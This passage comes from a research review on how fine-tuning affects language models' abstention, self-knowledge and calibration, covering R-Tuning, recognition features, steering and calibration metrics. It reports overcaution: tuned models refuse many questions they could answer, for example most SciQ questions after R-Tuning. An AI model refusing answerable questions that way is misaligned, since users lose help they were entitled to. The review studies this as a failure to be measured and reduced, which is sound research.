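They conclude that training on well-known facts is best even for a model that will be asked about obscure ones. Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite when they compared highly known facts with maybe-known ones, and Kaplan and colleagues found that practice on well-known facts harmed recall of weakly known ones. The studies may disagree partly because they separate well-known facts from lesser-known ones at different points. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, the better-known half of the questions would have consisted of nearly all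 the highly known and maybe-known facts together.

Evidence for the proposed mechanism is also mixed. Dang and colleagues' results on attention to names fit it, but Kaplan and colleagues' runs with frozen attention weights count against it.

### Truthful answers can contain less

Most instruction data consists of long responses that mix familiar and unfamiliar claims, so a developer can't simply relabel the unfamiliar ones as "I don't know". Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, removed the unfamiliar claims instead. They split each response into individual claims, estimated how uncertain the model was about each one, and discarded the most uncertain quarter. Another language model then rewrote what was left.

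They tested the results on 500 biographies and on descriptions of 500 things that have no Wikipedia page. An automatic fact-checker measured the share of true claims. GPT-4o separately judged how informative the responses were compared with a reference model's, with instructions to ignore whether they were true.

Removing the unfamiliar claims made the responses more truthful in all 32 comparisons, across two models and various amounts of training data. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on the full set of long answers, removing the unfamiliar claims raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 50.2% to 70.5%, but lowered its informativeness score from 15.6 to 10.0, where 50 would match the reference model.

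The trade-off differed between the two models. Informativeness fell in all 16 comparisons for Llama but rose in 11 of 16 for the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, whose gains in truthfulness were mostly smaller. Wu and colleagues suggest that more of the training data is unfamiliar to weaker models, so they have more to gain from the cuts. They also lose more of the detail that the data was meant to teach.

Another version kept the original responses and added a list of the claims the model was unsure about. This kept the responses informative, and the models learned to make such lists for their own new answers. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of doubtful claims that a model lists and the share of other claims that it leaves out, so chance is 50%. The models scored 57–72% at picking out claims they were uncertain about but only 50–55% at picking out false ones, so a model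 can learn to report its uncertainty without giving users much help in finding its errors.

### Can a model predict what it knows in other fields?

If a model has one general sense of familiarity, training it to use that sense on trivia questions should also help it do so on mathematics or computer code. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an early test in which researchers added an extra output to a language model and trained it on TriviaQA to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the model would answer correctly.

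The predictor also distinguished the mathematics and code questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, though its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Poor calibration matters when a model uses these probabilities to decide whether to abstain. If the predictor gave 30% to code questions that the model can answer and 10% to those it can't, it would rank them perfectly, but a model that abstained below 50% would refuse them all.

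The predictions also changed appropriately when the researchers added a relevant document or a hint to the prompt, so the predictor hadn't just learned which subjects were hard. In another experiment, two models of similar ability but different pretraining data were each somewhat better at predicting their own knowledge than the other's. Training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers, rather than the other model's, also helped it generalise slightly better. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* concludes that the generalisation was only partial.

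### Refusing too much on new subjects

*R-Tuning* (2023) claims that refusal is a general skill a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. Its method sorts training questions by whether the model already answers them correctly, and one version replaces the answers to the questions it gets wrong with refusals. Models trained this way refused nearly all questions in several sets of unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models mostly made up answers.

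A fair test of transfer also has to include questions the model can answer, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on unanswerable ones. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3 8B Instruct using ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about relations between things. They tested the model on other ParaRel questions and on three sets it had not trained on: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (questions people had typed into Google) and SciQ (science exam questions).

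The table separates questions the original model answered wrongly from those it answered correctly. The abstention rates are calculated from An and Xu's reported scores, assuming that R-Tuning did not turn any wrong answers into right ones.

| Test set | Abstained, originally wrong | Abstained, originally right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 75% | 14% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
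| TriviaQA | 73% | 51% | 68.4% | 26.3% |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 56% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| SciQ | 81% | 71% | 65.3% | 14.6% |

If R-Tuning did correct some wrong answers, needless refusals were even more common than this. In every set, the model refused about three-quarters or more of the questions it would have got wrong, so the habit of abstaining carried over almost completely. But the model lost most of its ability to choose which questions to refuse, and on SciQ it refused questions it could answer nearly as often as questions it couldn't.

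An and Xu summarise performance with a reliability score out of 100. It combines a score for answering known questions with a score for abstaining on unknown ones, and is low if either of them is low. By this measure, R-Tuning was often worse on new subjects than simply putting some examples of refusals in the original model's prompt:

| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
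| Refusal examples in the prompt | 63.2 | 44.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| An and Xu's reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

The method in the last row transferred much better. During training, the model gives ten answers to each question and says after each one whether it is "sure" or "unsure". It earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers have the same meaning as that one, and for "unsure" otherwise. The method also needs a reward for correct answers, because without it the model learned to earn the first reward by giving inconsistent wrong answers and calling itself unsure. With both rewards, accuracy on TriviaQA fell only from 68.4% to 61.7%, counting "unsure" as an abstention.

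When prompted to judge an answer it had already given, the untrained model scored only 55.0 on TriviaQA and below 30 on the other two new sets. Judging an answer afterward might make abstention easier, but it doesn't explain the improvement by itself. An and Xu credit both reinforcement learning and the separate reward for each answer. The reward also ties the model's stated confidence to its own consistency, which the model can assess in any subject.

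The choice of training questions seems to matter too. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, applied R-Tuning to the same model but trained it on TriviaQA, which covers a much wider range of subjects than ParaRel. The model's reliability was 74.4 on TriviaQA, 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ, a much smaller drop on new datasets than after training on ParaRel. The two studies graded answers differently, but the 24-point gap between them on SciQ is probably too large for grading alone to explain. Training on varied questions may make a model less likely to tie abstention to features of a single kind of question.

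They improved these scores to 77.1, 64.0 and 68.3 by leaving out training questions near the boundary of the model's knowledge. The labels on those questions are often wrong, because sorting questions by a single answer counts a lucky guess as knowledge and a badly formatted reply as ignorance.

Abstention can also carry over to a different kind of task. An and colleagues gave the models documents that contained the answers, so errors came from misreading rather than missing knowledge. The original model was right on 71.2% of the questions and wrong on 28.8%. After R-Tuning on TriviaQA, it was right on 61.0%, wrong on 11.8%, and abstained on 27.2%. Abstaining that often at random would have reduced correct answers by about 19 points instead of 10, and wrong answers by only 8 points instead of 17. The tuned model therefore had some sense of when it was misreading, although its R-Tuning had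 used only questions without documents.

The needless refusals never disappeared. An and colleagues also varied the proportion of "I don't know" answers in a training set of 20,000 questions. Raising it reduced the number of wrong answers but also the number of right ones, and they concluded that this kind of training can't eliminate both wrong answers and needless refusals at once.

### Training a model to say whether it knows

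A model that refuses more often doesn't necessarily know more about its own knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to separate the two. They put each TriviaQA question to a model and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. Their measure compares how often the model says "yes" about questions it gets right (hits) and questions it gets wrong (false alarms):

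*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance along a normal curve. A model that answers "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0, whether that is always, never or half the time. Becoming equally more cautious in both cases therefore doesn't raise the score.

The training method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights. It tests every copy, then moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A copy gets 2 points for a right answer with a "yes", 1 for any answer with a "no", and 0 for a wrong answer with a "yes". A right answer always scores at least as high as a wrong one, so failing deliberately and then admitting ignorance can't raise the score above that of a right answer.

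Before training, Qwen 2.5 3B said it knew the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, a *d*′ of 0.29. After training, the rates were 71% and 31%, and *d*′ was 1.02. (These percentages were calculated from the researchers' other figures.) The model became more willing to say that it knew and better at telling when it did.

Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over from English TriviaQA to other question sets and other languages without more training. It also extended to invented facts that they had taught the model beforehand, although the training never asked whether the model knew them. This is hard to explain if self-knowledge is only a separate memory for each question, because the model had no earlier record of success or failure on these facts. Even so, the trained model claimed to know the answers to nearly a third of the questions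 it got wrong.

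## Is there an internal signal for "I know this", and does fine-tuning move it?

Some language models have an internal signal that distinguishes names they know facts about from names they don't. Amplifying it can make a model invent facts or refuse to answer, although the best-studied version seems to explain only a small part of ordinary refusals. A fine-tuned model might stop abstaining because the signal has changed or because its effect on the model's answers has. Experiments have not yet clearly separated these possibilities.

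### One feature for players, films, songs and cities

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Single numbers rarely mean much on their own, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers that vary with some property of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that finds candidate directions automatically. It learns to rebuild each list of activations, *x*, from a large dictionary of directions while using as few of them as possible:

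*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *a* is the strength of that direction in the current token. For any one token, almost all the strengths are zero. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature, and many correspond to something a person can describe.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that show whether Google's Gemma 2 models know a person, place or work. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them, such as one naming the director of *12 Angry Men*. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. A few labels may be wrong, because a model can correctly guess facts about something it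 doesn't know.

They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

separation score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

A feature active on 90% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 for films. The researchers calculated this score for each of the four types of entity and kept the lowest. A feature that scored 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.1 for songs would get 0.1 overall. They chose the feature with the highest minimum as their "unknown entity" feature, and found a "known entity" feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

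In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", but not on the real names they resemble. The most general features were in the middle layers. The researchers checked these features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity features were more active, as expected.

The same feature works for players, films, songs and cities, which suggests that the model doesn't register its ignorance separately for each subject. Training could therefore change the model's behaviour on all four at once through this feature, as the trait account requires. But the test covered only whole entities, so it doesn't show that the same feature responds when a model knows a person well but not their birthday.

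### Turning the signal up

Steering tests what a direction does by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

*x*(new) = *x* + *αd*

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model refused some of them. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost all of them, whatever the type of entity, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

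Steering towards "known" had a weaker effect. It made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss, but lowered the overall refusal rate only slightly. The effects were also smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features came from the base model, which Google had not yet trained to decline questions, but they also affected refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model learned to abstain selectively only when the questions labeled "I don't know" in training were ones it didn't know the answer to.

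The signal also affects recall. Steering towards "unknown" reduced later layers' attention to a name, even a known one. Dang and colleagues saw attention to names weaken during training on unknown facts. It is unclear whether the same feature causes both effects.

### Refusal as the default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related mechanism in more detail in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They gave it an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. It replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features caused this reply. These features are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and unfamiliar names make them more active.

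When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The same circuit can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Its features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model declined to answer. The model had apparently recognised the name without knowing the answer, so recognising a name is an imperfect proxy for knowing a particular fact about the person.

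The circuit is also only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect.

Neither the trait account nor the per-fact account fully fits this arrangement. The "can't answer" features are common to all questions, so weakening them could make a model guess about everything. But whether they are suppressed depends on what the model has stored about each name. Training on 300 stationmasters could make the model treat those names and similar ones as familiar while it stays cautious about drug doses, or it could weaken the shared default of not answering and make the model less cautious about both.

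### Does the model normally rely on this signal?

The steering that made Gemma refuse almost always was about twice as large as the activations it was added to. Steering this strong might trigger processes that play no part in normal refusals, so Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same features at the values they take on ordinary questions.

They paired questions about known and unknown entities, then copied the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one. They measured how much of the natural difference in abstention this reproduced:

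(abstention with the copied value − abstention on known entities) / (abstention on unknown entities − abstention on known entities)

As a made-up example, suppose a model abstains on 10% of known questions and 70% of unknown ones. If copying the feature's value from unknown questions into known ones raises abstention there to 13%, the feature has reproduced 3 points of the 60-point difference, or 5%. Che and Li found that copying either of the published features reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. A separate direction for refusing instructions had an effect at its natural values, so the method could detect an effect when there was one.

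The dictionary might have split the signal across several features, so the researchers also tested the average difference between activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this broader signal into questions about known entities reproduced much of the abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown entities had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removal had a larger effect and copying had a smaller one. Weak removal results don't prove that the signal is irrelevant, because other parts of the model may carry the same information. But they make it hard to treat a single feature as the switch for abstention.

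Other work suggests that recognising ignorance and starting a refusal are partly separate. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied a direction in the activations near the end of Qwen3-1.7B that distinguishes upcoming refusals from invented answers. Pushing the activations one way along this direction made every reply in the test begin like a refusal, but only about a third ended up as refusals, while the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the same kind of opening words without changing the activations produced refusals at the same rate.

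Pushing the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers but didn't change answers that were already correct. This late direction therefore seems to control whether the model begins a refusal, not what it knows.

Refusals may also have little to do with familiarity. In Kazei's test, Qwen refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. Nearly every question about such events named a year. Qwen answered 156 questions about older facts incorrectly instead of refusing. It seems to have learned to refuse questions about recent dates, but not to be similarly cautious about obscure older facts.

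Similar gaps between information and behaviour appear in newer and larger models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. Just before a model wrote its first token, they compared the highest score for a token that would begin an answer with the highest score for one that would begin an abstention:

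*Δ* = best answering score − best abstaining score

The sign of the margin *Δ* matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.81). Even so, *Δ* was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models leaned towards answering them.

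Nguyen and colleagues traced these errors to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Earlier components pushed the models towards answering, and later ones counteracted this, often too weakly. Strengthening the later components by a factor of 1,000 hardly reduced unsupported answers. But a small classifier using the components' activity made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did, so the components contained useful information that did not affect the final choice.

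This differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and recognition has to override it. The difference may come from the questions as well as the models. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information, so an unfamiliar name was not usually the problem.

The connection to behaviour also varies between models. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports an experiment that steered models along directions for whether a maths problem is solvable and whether the model says so. The steering changed abstention in two Qwen3 models but not in Gemma 4 31B or Llama 3.1 8B, even though it shifted their internal representations as intended.

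### Known and unknown questions merge after fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models had almost completely stopped abstaining, also examined activations before and after training. They plotted the final-layer activations for the last token of each question along the main directions of variation among their questions about made-up concepts. In the original Llama 3 8B, common factual questions formed a group clearly separate from questions about invented contracts and authors.

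After full fine-tuning on the contracts, the groups merged. The contract questions were supposed to move, since the model had learned their answers. But the questions about invented authors, which it had never trained on, also became indistinguishable from ordinary factual questions. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the separation too. SEAT, the paper's method for preserving abstention, kept the questions about invented authors separate.

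Such a plot leaves out most dimensions of the activations, so groups that overlap in it may be separate in the dimensions it omits. It also shows the last stage before the model produces a token. By then, activations for questions the model will answer should look alike, whether or not an earlier layer encoded a name as unfamiliar.

Shen and colleagues support their interpretation with a mathematical bound. Let *A* be a model's average tendency to abstain, from 0 to 1, on questions where it should. Then

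|*A*(after) − *A*(before)| ≤ *L* × ‖*W*‖ × *D*.

*D* is the average distance that fine-tuning moves the final activations for those questions. The matrix *W* turns the activations into a score for each possible next token, and a change in the activations changes these scores by at most ‖*W*‖ times as much. That change in the scores then changes the tendency to abstain by at most *L* times as much.

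If *L* × ‖*W*‖ is 2 and *A* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the activations must have moved by at least 0.4 on average. Abstention can fall a lot only if the activations move a lot, so limiting their movement can protect abstention.

A large movement in activations does not imply a large change in abstention. An average movement of 10 would allow a change of up to 20, which is more than is possible on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound would not show whether abstention had fallen. Activations could also move a long way in directions that don't affect abstention. The formula treats *W* as fixed, although full fine-tuning can change it. Shen and colleagues call the bound "intentionally modest".

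Most importantly, the bound can't show why a model stops abstaining. The token scores are calculated directly from the final activations, so with *W* fixed, any cause must change those activations.

### Three changes that would look the same from outside

A simplified formula shows what might have changed earlier in the model. Let *s* be the strength of the recognition signal, from 0 for a completely unfamiliar name to 1 for a very familiar one. Refusal is the default, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and recognition reduces it. The model abstains if

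*r* × (1 − *s*) > *c*,

where *r* is the strength of the link from the signal to refusal and *c* is the pull towards giving an answer. Suppose *r* is 1 and *c* is 0.5. A stationmaster with a recognition signal of 0.2 gives 0.8, so the model abstains. A celebrity with a signal of 0.9 gives 0.1, so it answers.

Fine-tuning could make the model guess about the stationmaster in three ways:

| Change | Example | What the model still declines | Effect of restoring the original recognition signal |
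|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition fires too easily | *s* rises from 0.2 to 0.7 | Names that still seem unfamiliar | Abstention returns |
| The threshold for answering drops | *c* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | Only the least familiar names | None |
| The link to refusal breaks | *r* falls from 1 to 0.1 | Nothing | None |

In the second row, the recognition threshold for answering drops from 0.5 to 0.1. To distinguish this from a broken link, researchers could set the recognition signal to zero. A model with a lower threshold would then abstain, but one with a broken link would still answer.

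If recognition fires too easily only for names like those in training, the damage should be limited to such names, as the per-fact account predicts. A lower threshold or a broken link would affect every subject, as the trait account predicts. Recognition could also fire too easily for all names, so a change in the signal would fit either account. To decide between them, researchers would have to measure the signal for names both similar and dissimilar to the training examples.

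### What the evidence favours

The closest existing test is in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones in the original Llama 3.1 8B. The probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model that had begun to invent answers, so the researchers concluded that this model still recognised the limits of its knowledge but had lost the ability to express them.

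This is good evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the information, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning made the model treat names as familiar more readily. AUROC, the measure used for the probes, depends only on how questions rank against each other. If fine-tuning raised the recognition signal equally for every question, the AUROC would stay the same, yet many unfamiliar names could cross the threshold at which the model answers. The probes also used questions with false premises, and a model may be able to identify a false premise without any sense of whether it knows a name.

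Fine-tuning also left the link to refusal partly intact. Across five tests, the fine-tuned model still refused unanswerable questions an average of about 31 percentage points more often than answerable ones. Restoring selected neurons' original weights, with some adjustments, widened the gap to 42.6 points. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons widened it to 36.3 points, nearly half the improvement, so much of the recovery didn't depend on finding the particular neurons that control honesty.

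Other fine-tuned models also suggest a change in something shared. Ellinger and Groh's Gemma stopped abstaining on new kinds of question after training mostly on answers it already gave consistently. Training on familiar names probably does little to make a model treat unfamiliar ones as known, so a lower threshold or a weaker link explains this more easily. But in Shen and colleagues' experiments, training the model to treat renamed copies of its examples as unknown restored much of its abstention. That result is consistent with recognition spreading to similar names, and both changes may happen together.

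Training on unknown facts changes the activity of some of a model's features, though not necessarily those for recognition. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven mixtures of known and unknown facts and looked for features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. They then steered one feature at a time in the models trained only on unknown facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering the best feature raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, compared with 33.3% for a model trained only on known facts.

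The model trained on known facts also got most of the recovered answers right, so steering seems to have restored access to stored facts. The largest gains were in questions about countries, capitals and countries of origin, and two of the most useful features in Llama respond to places. This looks more like disrupted retrieval of certain kinds of answer than a change in a general sense of knowing. However, these were base models that hadn't been trained to abstain, so the experiment could only detect factual forgetting.

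A decisive experiment would track the recognition signal in one chat model as it is fine-tuned on unknown facts, and measure how often the model abstains on names that resemble the training examples and on names that don't. Researchers would then copy the original model's signal into the fine-tuned model, much as Che and Li copied values between questions, and check whether it abstained again. None of the experiments described here combines these steps. The test would also need a better measure of recognition than the published Gemma features, which carry so little of the difference between known and unknown names that restoring them might have no effect even if recognition had changed.

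## Does fine-tuning change how confident a model is?

Fine-tuning often makes a model overconfident in its answers, even on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover. Learning new facts doesn't seem to be the main cause, because in the most direct comparison, training on facts a model already knew made it more overconfident than training on facts it didn't know. Confidence also depends on things unrelated to stored facts, such as whether a prompt presents an answer as the model's own.

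### How to measure calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins that are each 10 points wide. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|, summed over the bins.

Here *n* is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. In the invented stationmaster test, Model A gave 95% confidence to six right answers and 10% to four wrong ones. Its ECE is

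6/10 × |100 − 95| + 4/10 × |0 − 10| = 7 points.

Model B gave 60% to all seven of its answers and got six right, so its ECE is 26 points.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. Model B is underconfident, but a model with 86% confidence that was right 60% of the time would have the same ECE. ECE also doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that got six out of ten answers right and gave each one 60% confidence would have a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the four mistakes.

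Researchers can measure confidence from token probabilities or from the model's own words. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability the model gives to each answer letter. They can also ask the model how sure it is, and it might reply "90%" or "high". That reply is also generated text, so training could change how a model talks about its confidence without changing the probabilities of its answers.

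Language models' stated confidence is usually too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models claimed 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on easy science questions and most overconfident on hard tasks. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest range, one year either way, their average estimate was 34.2%, while the actual chance was 9.6%.

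Confidence falls too little as questions get harder, and it could also fall too little when fine-tuning makes a model forget facts. If fine-tuning cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 60% and its confidence stayed at 80%, the model would become overconfident even though its confidence hadn't risen.

### Facts the model already knew

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's existing knowledge affects its calibration. They sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, into known and unknown, using a method based on SLiCK. They built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. They measured confidence from token probabilities.

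The model's calibration became worse as the share of known questions in the training set grew. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones increased the calibration error. The same pattern appeared on two tests the model had not trained on, one of science exam questions and one of mathematics. Accuracy showed no regular trend across the six training sets, so forgetting does not explain the result. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, and in Llama after training on medical questions without answer options.

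This seems to happen because a model learns known examples quickly and training then continues. If the model already gives a training answer a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.105 (−ln 0.9). Raising the probability to 99% cuts the loss to 0.010 but doesn't change the answer. In the run on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. In the run on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

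Training on known questions also made confidence less informative. The model's average confidence was above 85% whether its answers were right or wrong. After 600 steps, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the model trained on unknown questions.

This complicates the idea that new facts make models overconfident by teaching them to answer without a basis. The two findings are compatible, because the multiple-choice tests required an answer to every question. A model could have become more willing to guess in open conversation while assigning sensible probabilities to the four answer letters. Training time may matter too. Gekhman and colleagues saw most of the forgetting only after their model had memorised the unknown facts, when training would presumably start to inflate confidence in those answers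 as well.

"Unknown" may also mean something different on a multiple-choice test. Random guesses would sometimes be right, so a model that never gets a question right in many attempts probably tends to give a particular wrong answer. Training on such questions corrects the model's mistakes, which might well make it less confident. This can't be the whole explanation, since the medical questions weren't multiple-choice.

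Models can be underconfident about the new facts they are taught. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, studied editing methods that make a model give a chosen new answer, for instance that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. On reworded questions, the two methods that reliably changed the answer usually left the model less confident than its accuracy warranted. They suggest that an edit counts as finished once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, even if its probability is still modest. They did not test unrelated facts.

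### Correcting overconfidence across subjects

Removing known examples from the training data is not a reliable remedy. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another. Their alternative, CogCalib, keeps all the examples but treats the known ones differently. During training it counts an example as known if its loss is below a cutoff, which it updates as the model learns. It then adds a penalty for overconfidence on those examples only:

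total loss = ordinary loss + *α* × penalty (if known)

The weight *α* sets the strength of the penalty. One version uses label smoothing, which lowers the target for the right answer below 100%. With four options and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the targets would be 92.5% for the right answer and 2.5% for each of the others. Another version penalises the model for concentrating its probability on too few answers. Accuracy fell when the penalties also applied to unknown examples.

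CogCalib reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the ECE, in points, of models trained only on OpenBookQA:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | CogCalib, label smoothing | CogCalib, concentration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Harder science exam | 18.0 | 15.9 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
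| Business | 18.4 | 16.1 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| History | 19.2 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| Psychology | 23.4 | 21.3 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

A penalty applied only to science questions made the model much less overconfident about history and psychology, as the trait account predicts. Accuracy stayed about the same. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so it shows that the choice of training method affects confidence across subjects, but not how much ordinary fine-tuning had raised that confidence.

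Temperature scaling tests whether one adjustment is enough to correct a model's confidence. It divides all of the model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and a constant above 1 lowers confidence on every question. If fine-tuning inflated confidence evenly, the constant that worked best for one dataset should also work for others. In the table, temperature scaling helped only a little. For the model trained on the medical questions without options, the best constant for those questions raised the ECE on OpenBookQA from 8.0 to 54.8 points. Confidence may therefore be fairly general across subjects in one question format but not across formats.

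Developers can also train a model to estimate its confidence directly. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) reports that the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before this training and 0.73 afterwards. The models stated their confidence in words before the training, but researchers read it from their activations afterwards, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

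The training target also matters. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-4.1-mini models that learned to state how consistently they answered a question. They remained overconfident, because a model can repeat a mistake consistently, as Gemma did with Harold Urey's birth year. Researchers reduced this overconfidence by converting each level of consistency into the accuracy they had observed at that level.

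### Do a few new facts change confidence elsewhere?

No study appears to have trained a model on a handful of new facts and then measured its calibration on unrelated subjects, with a second model trained on known facts for comparison. Two experiments come close, but they used larger training sets and had no such comparison.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained Qwen3 4B on about 3,600 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then gave it TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, which is the average of

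(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Higher scores are worse. After ordinary fine-tuning, the score rose by 14.7 points on a scale of 100.

However, accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by 13.9 points. If the model's confidence stayed at *c*, each right answer that became wrong would add *c*² − (1 − *c*)², or 2*c* − 1, to the total before averaging, which is close to 1 for a very confident model. The lost accuracy could therefore account for nearly all of the increase, even if the model's confidence did not change.

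A gentler training method gives clearer evidence of a change in calibration. Prashant and colleagues set the learning rate in proportion to 1/√loss, so training took smaller steps on material the model predicted poorly. The model learned about the invented authors equally well and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, but its Brier score still rose by 9.1 points. If accuracy fell by a similar amount when the model also had to state its confidence, most of that increase must come from a poorer match between confidence and correctness on individual questions. The result doesn't show whether the model became too sure of wrong answers or less sure of right ones.

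The other experiment found almost no change in ECE. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used gentle LoRA training to replace facts in Qwen 2.5 7B with false ones, one at a time. The researcher then tested it on MMLU:

| Facts replaced | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.75% | 29.6 points |
| 100 | 62.75% | 29.3 points |
| 1,000 | 62.75% | 29.9 points |

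Random weight changes of about the same size as an editing method's moved the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than this. Training on new facts therefore doesn't always make a model more overconfident about other subjects. But these facts contradicted what the model already knew, and training on them may not have the same effect as training on facts about people or places absent from its earlier training.

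The edits did make the model's confidence much less useful for predicting which of its decisions were right, a change that ECE could not detect. Anand tested the model on 174 facts that the edits had not touched, showing it passages that sometimes contradicted its memory. Confidence was the gap between the log probabilities of the remembered answer and the rival one. After 1,000 edits, the error rate among the quarter of decisions with the highest confidence rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random weight changes had almost no effect on how well confidence ranked the decisions.

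This damage extended to facts that had no person or place in common with the edits. But choosing between a document and a memory is a different task from recalling an answer. The size of the effect also varied more than threefold in a second model, Mistral 7B, when only the order of the same 1,000 edits changed.

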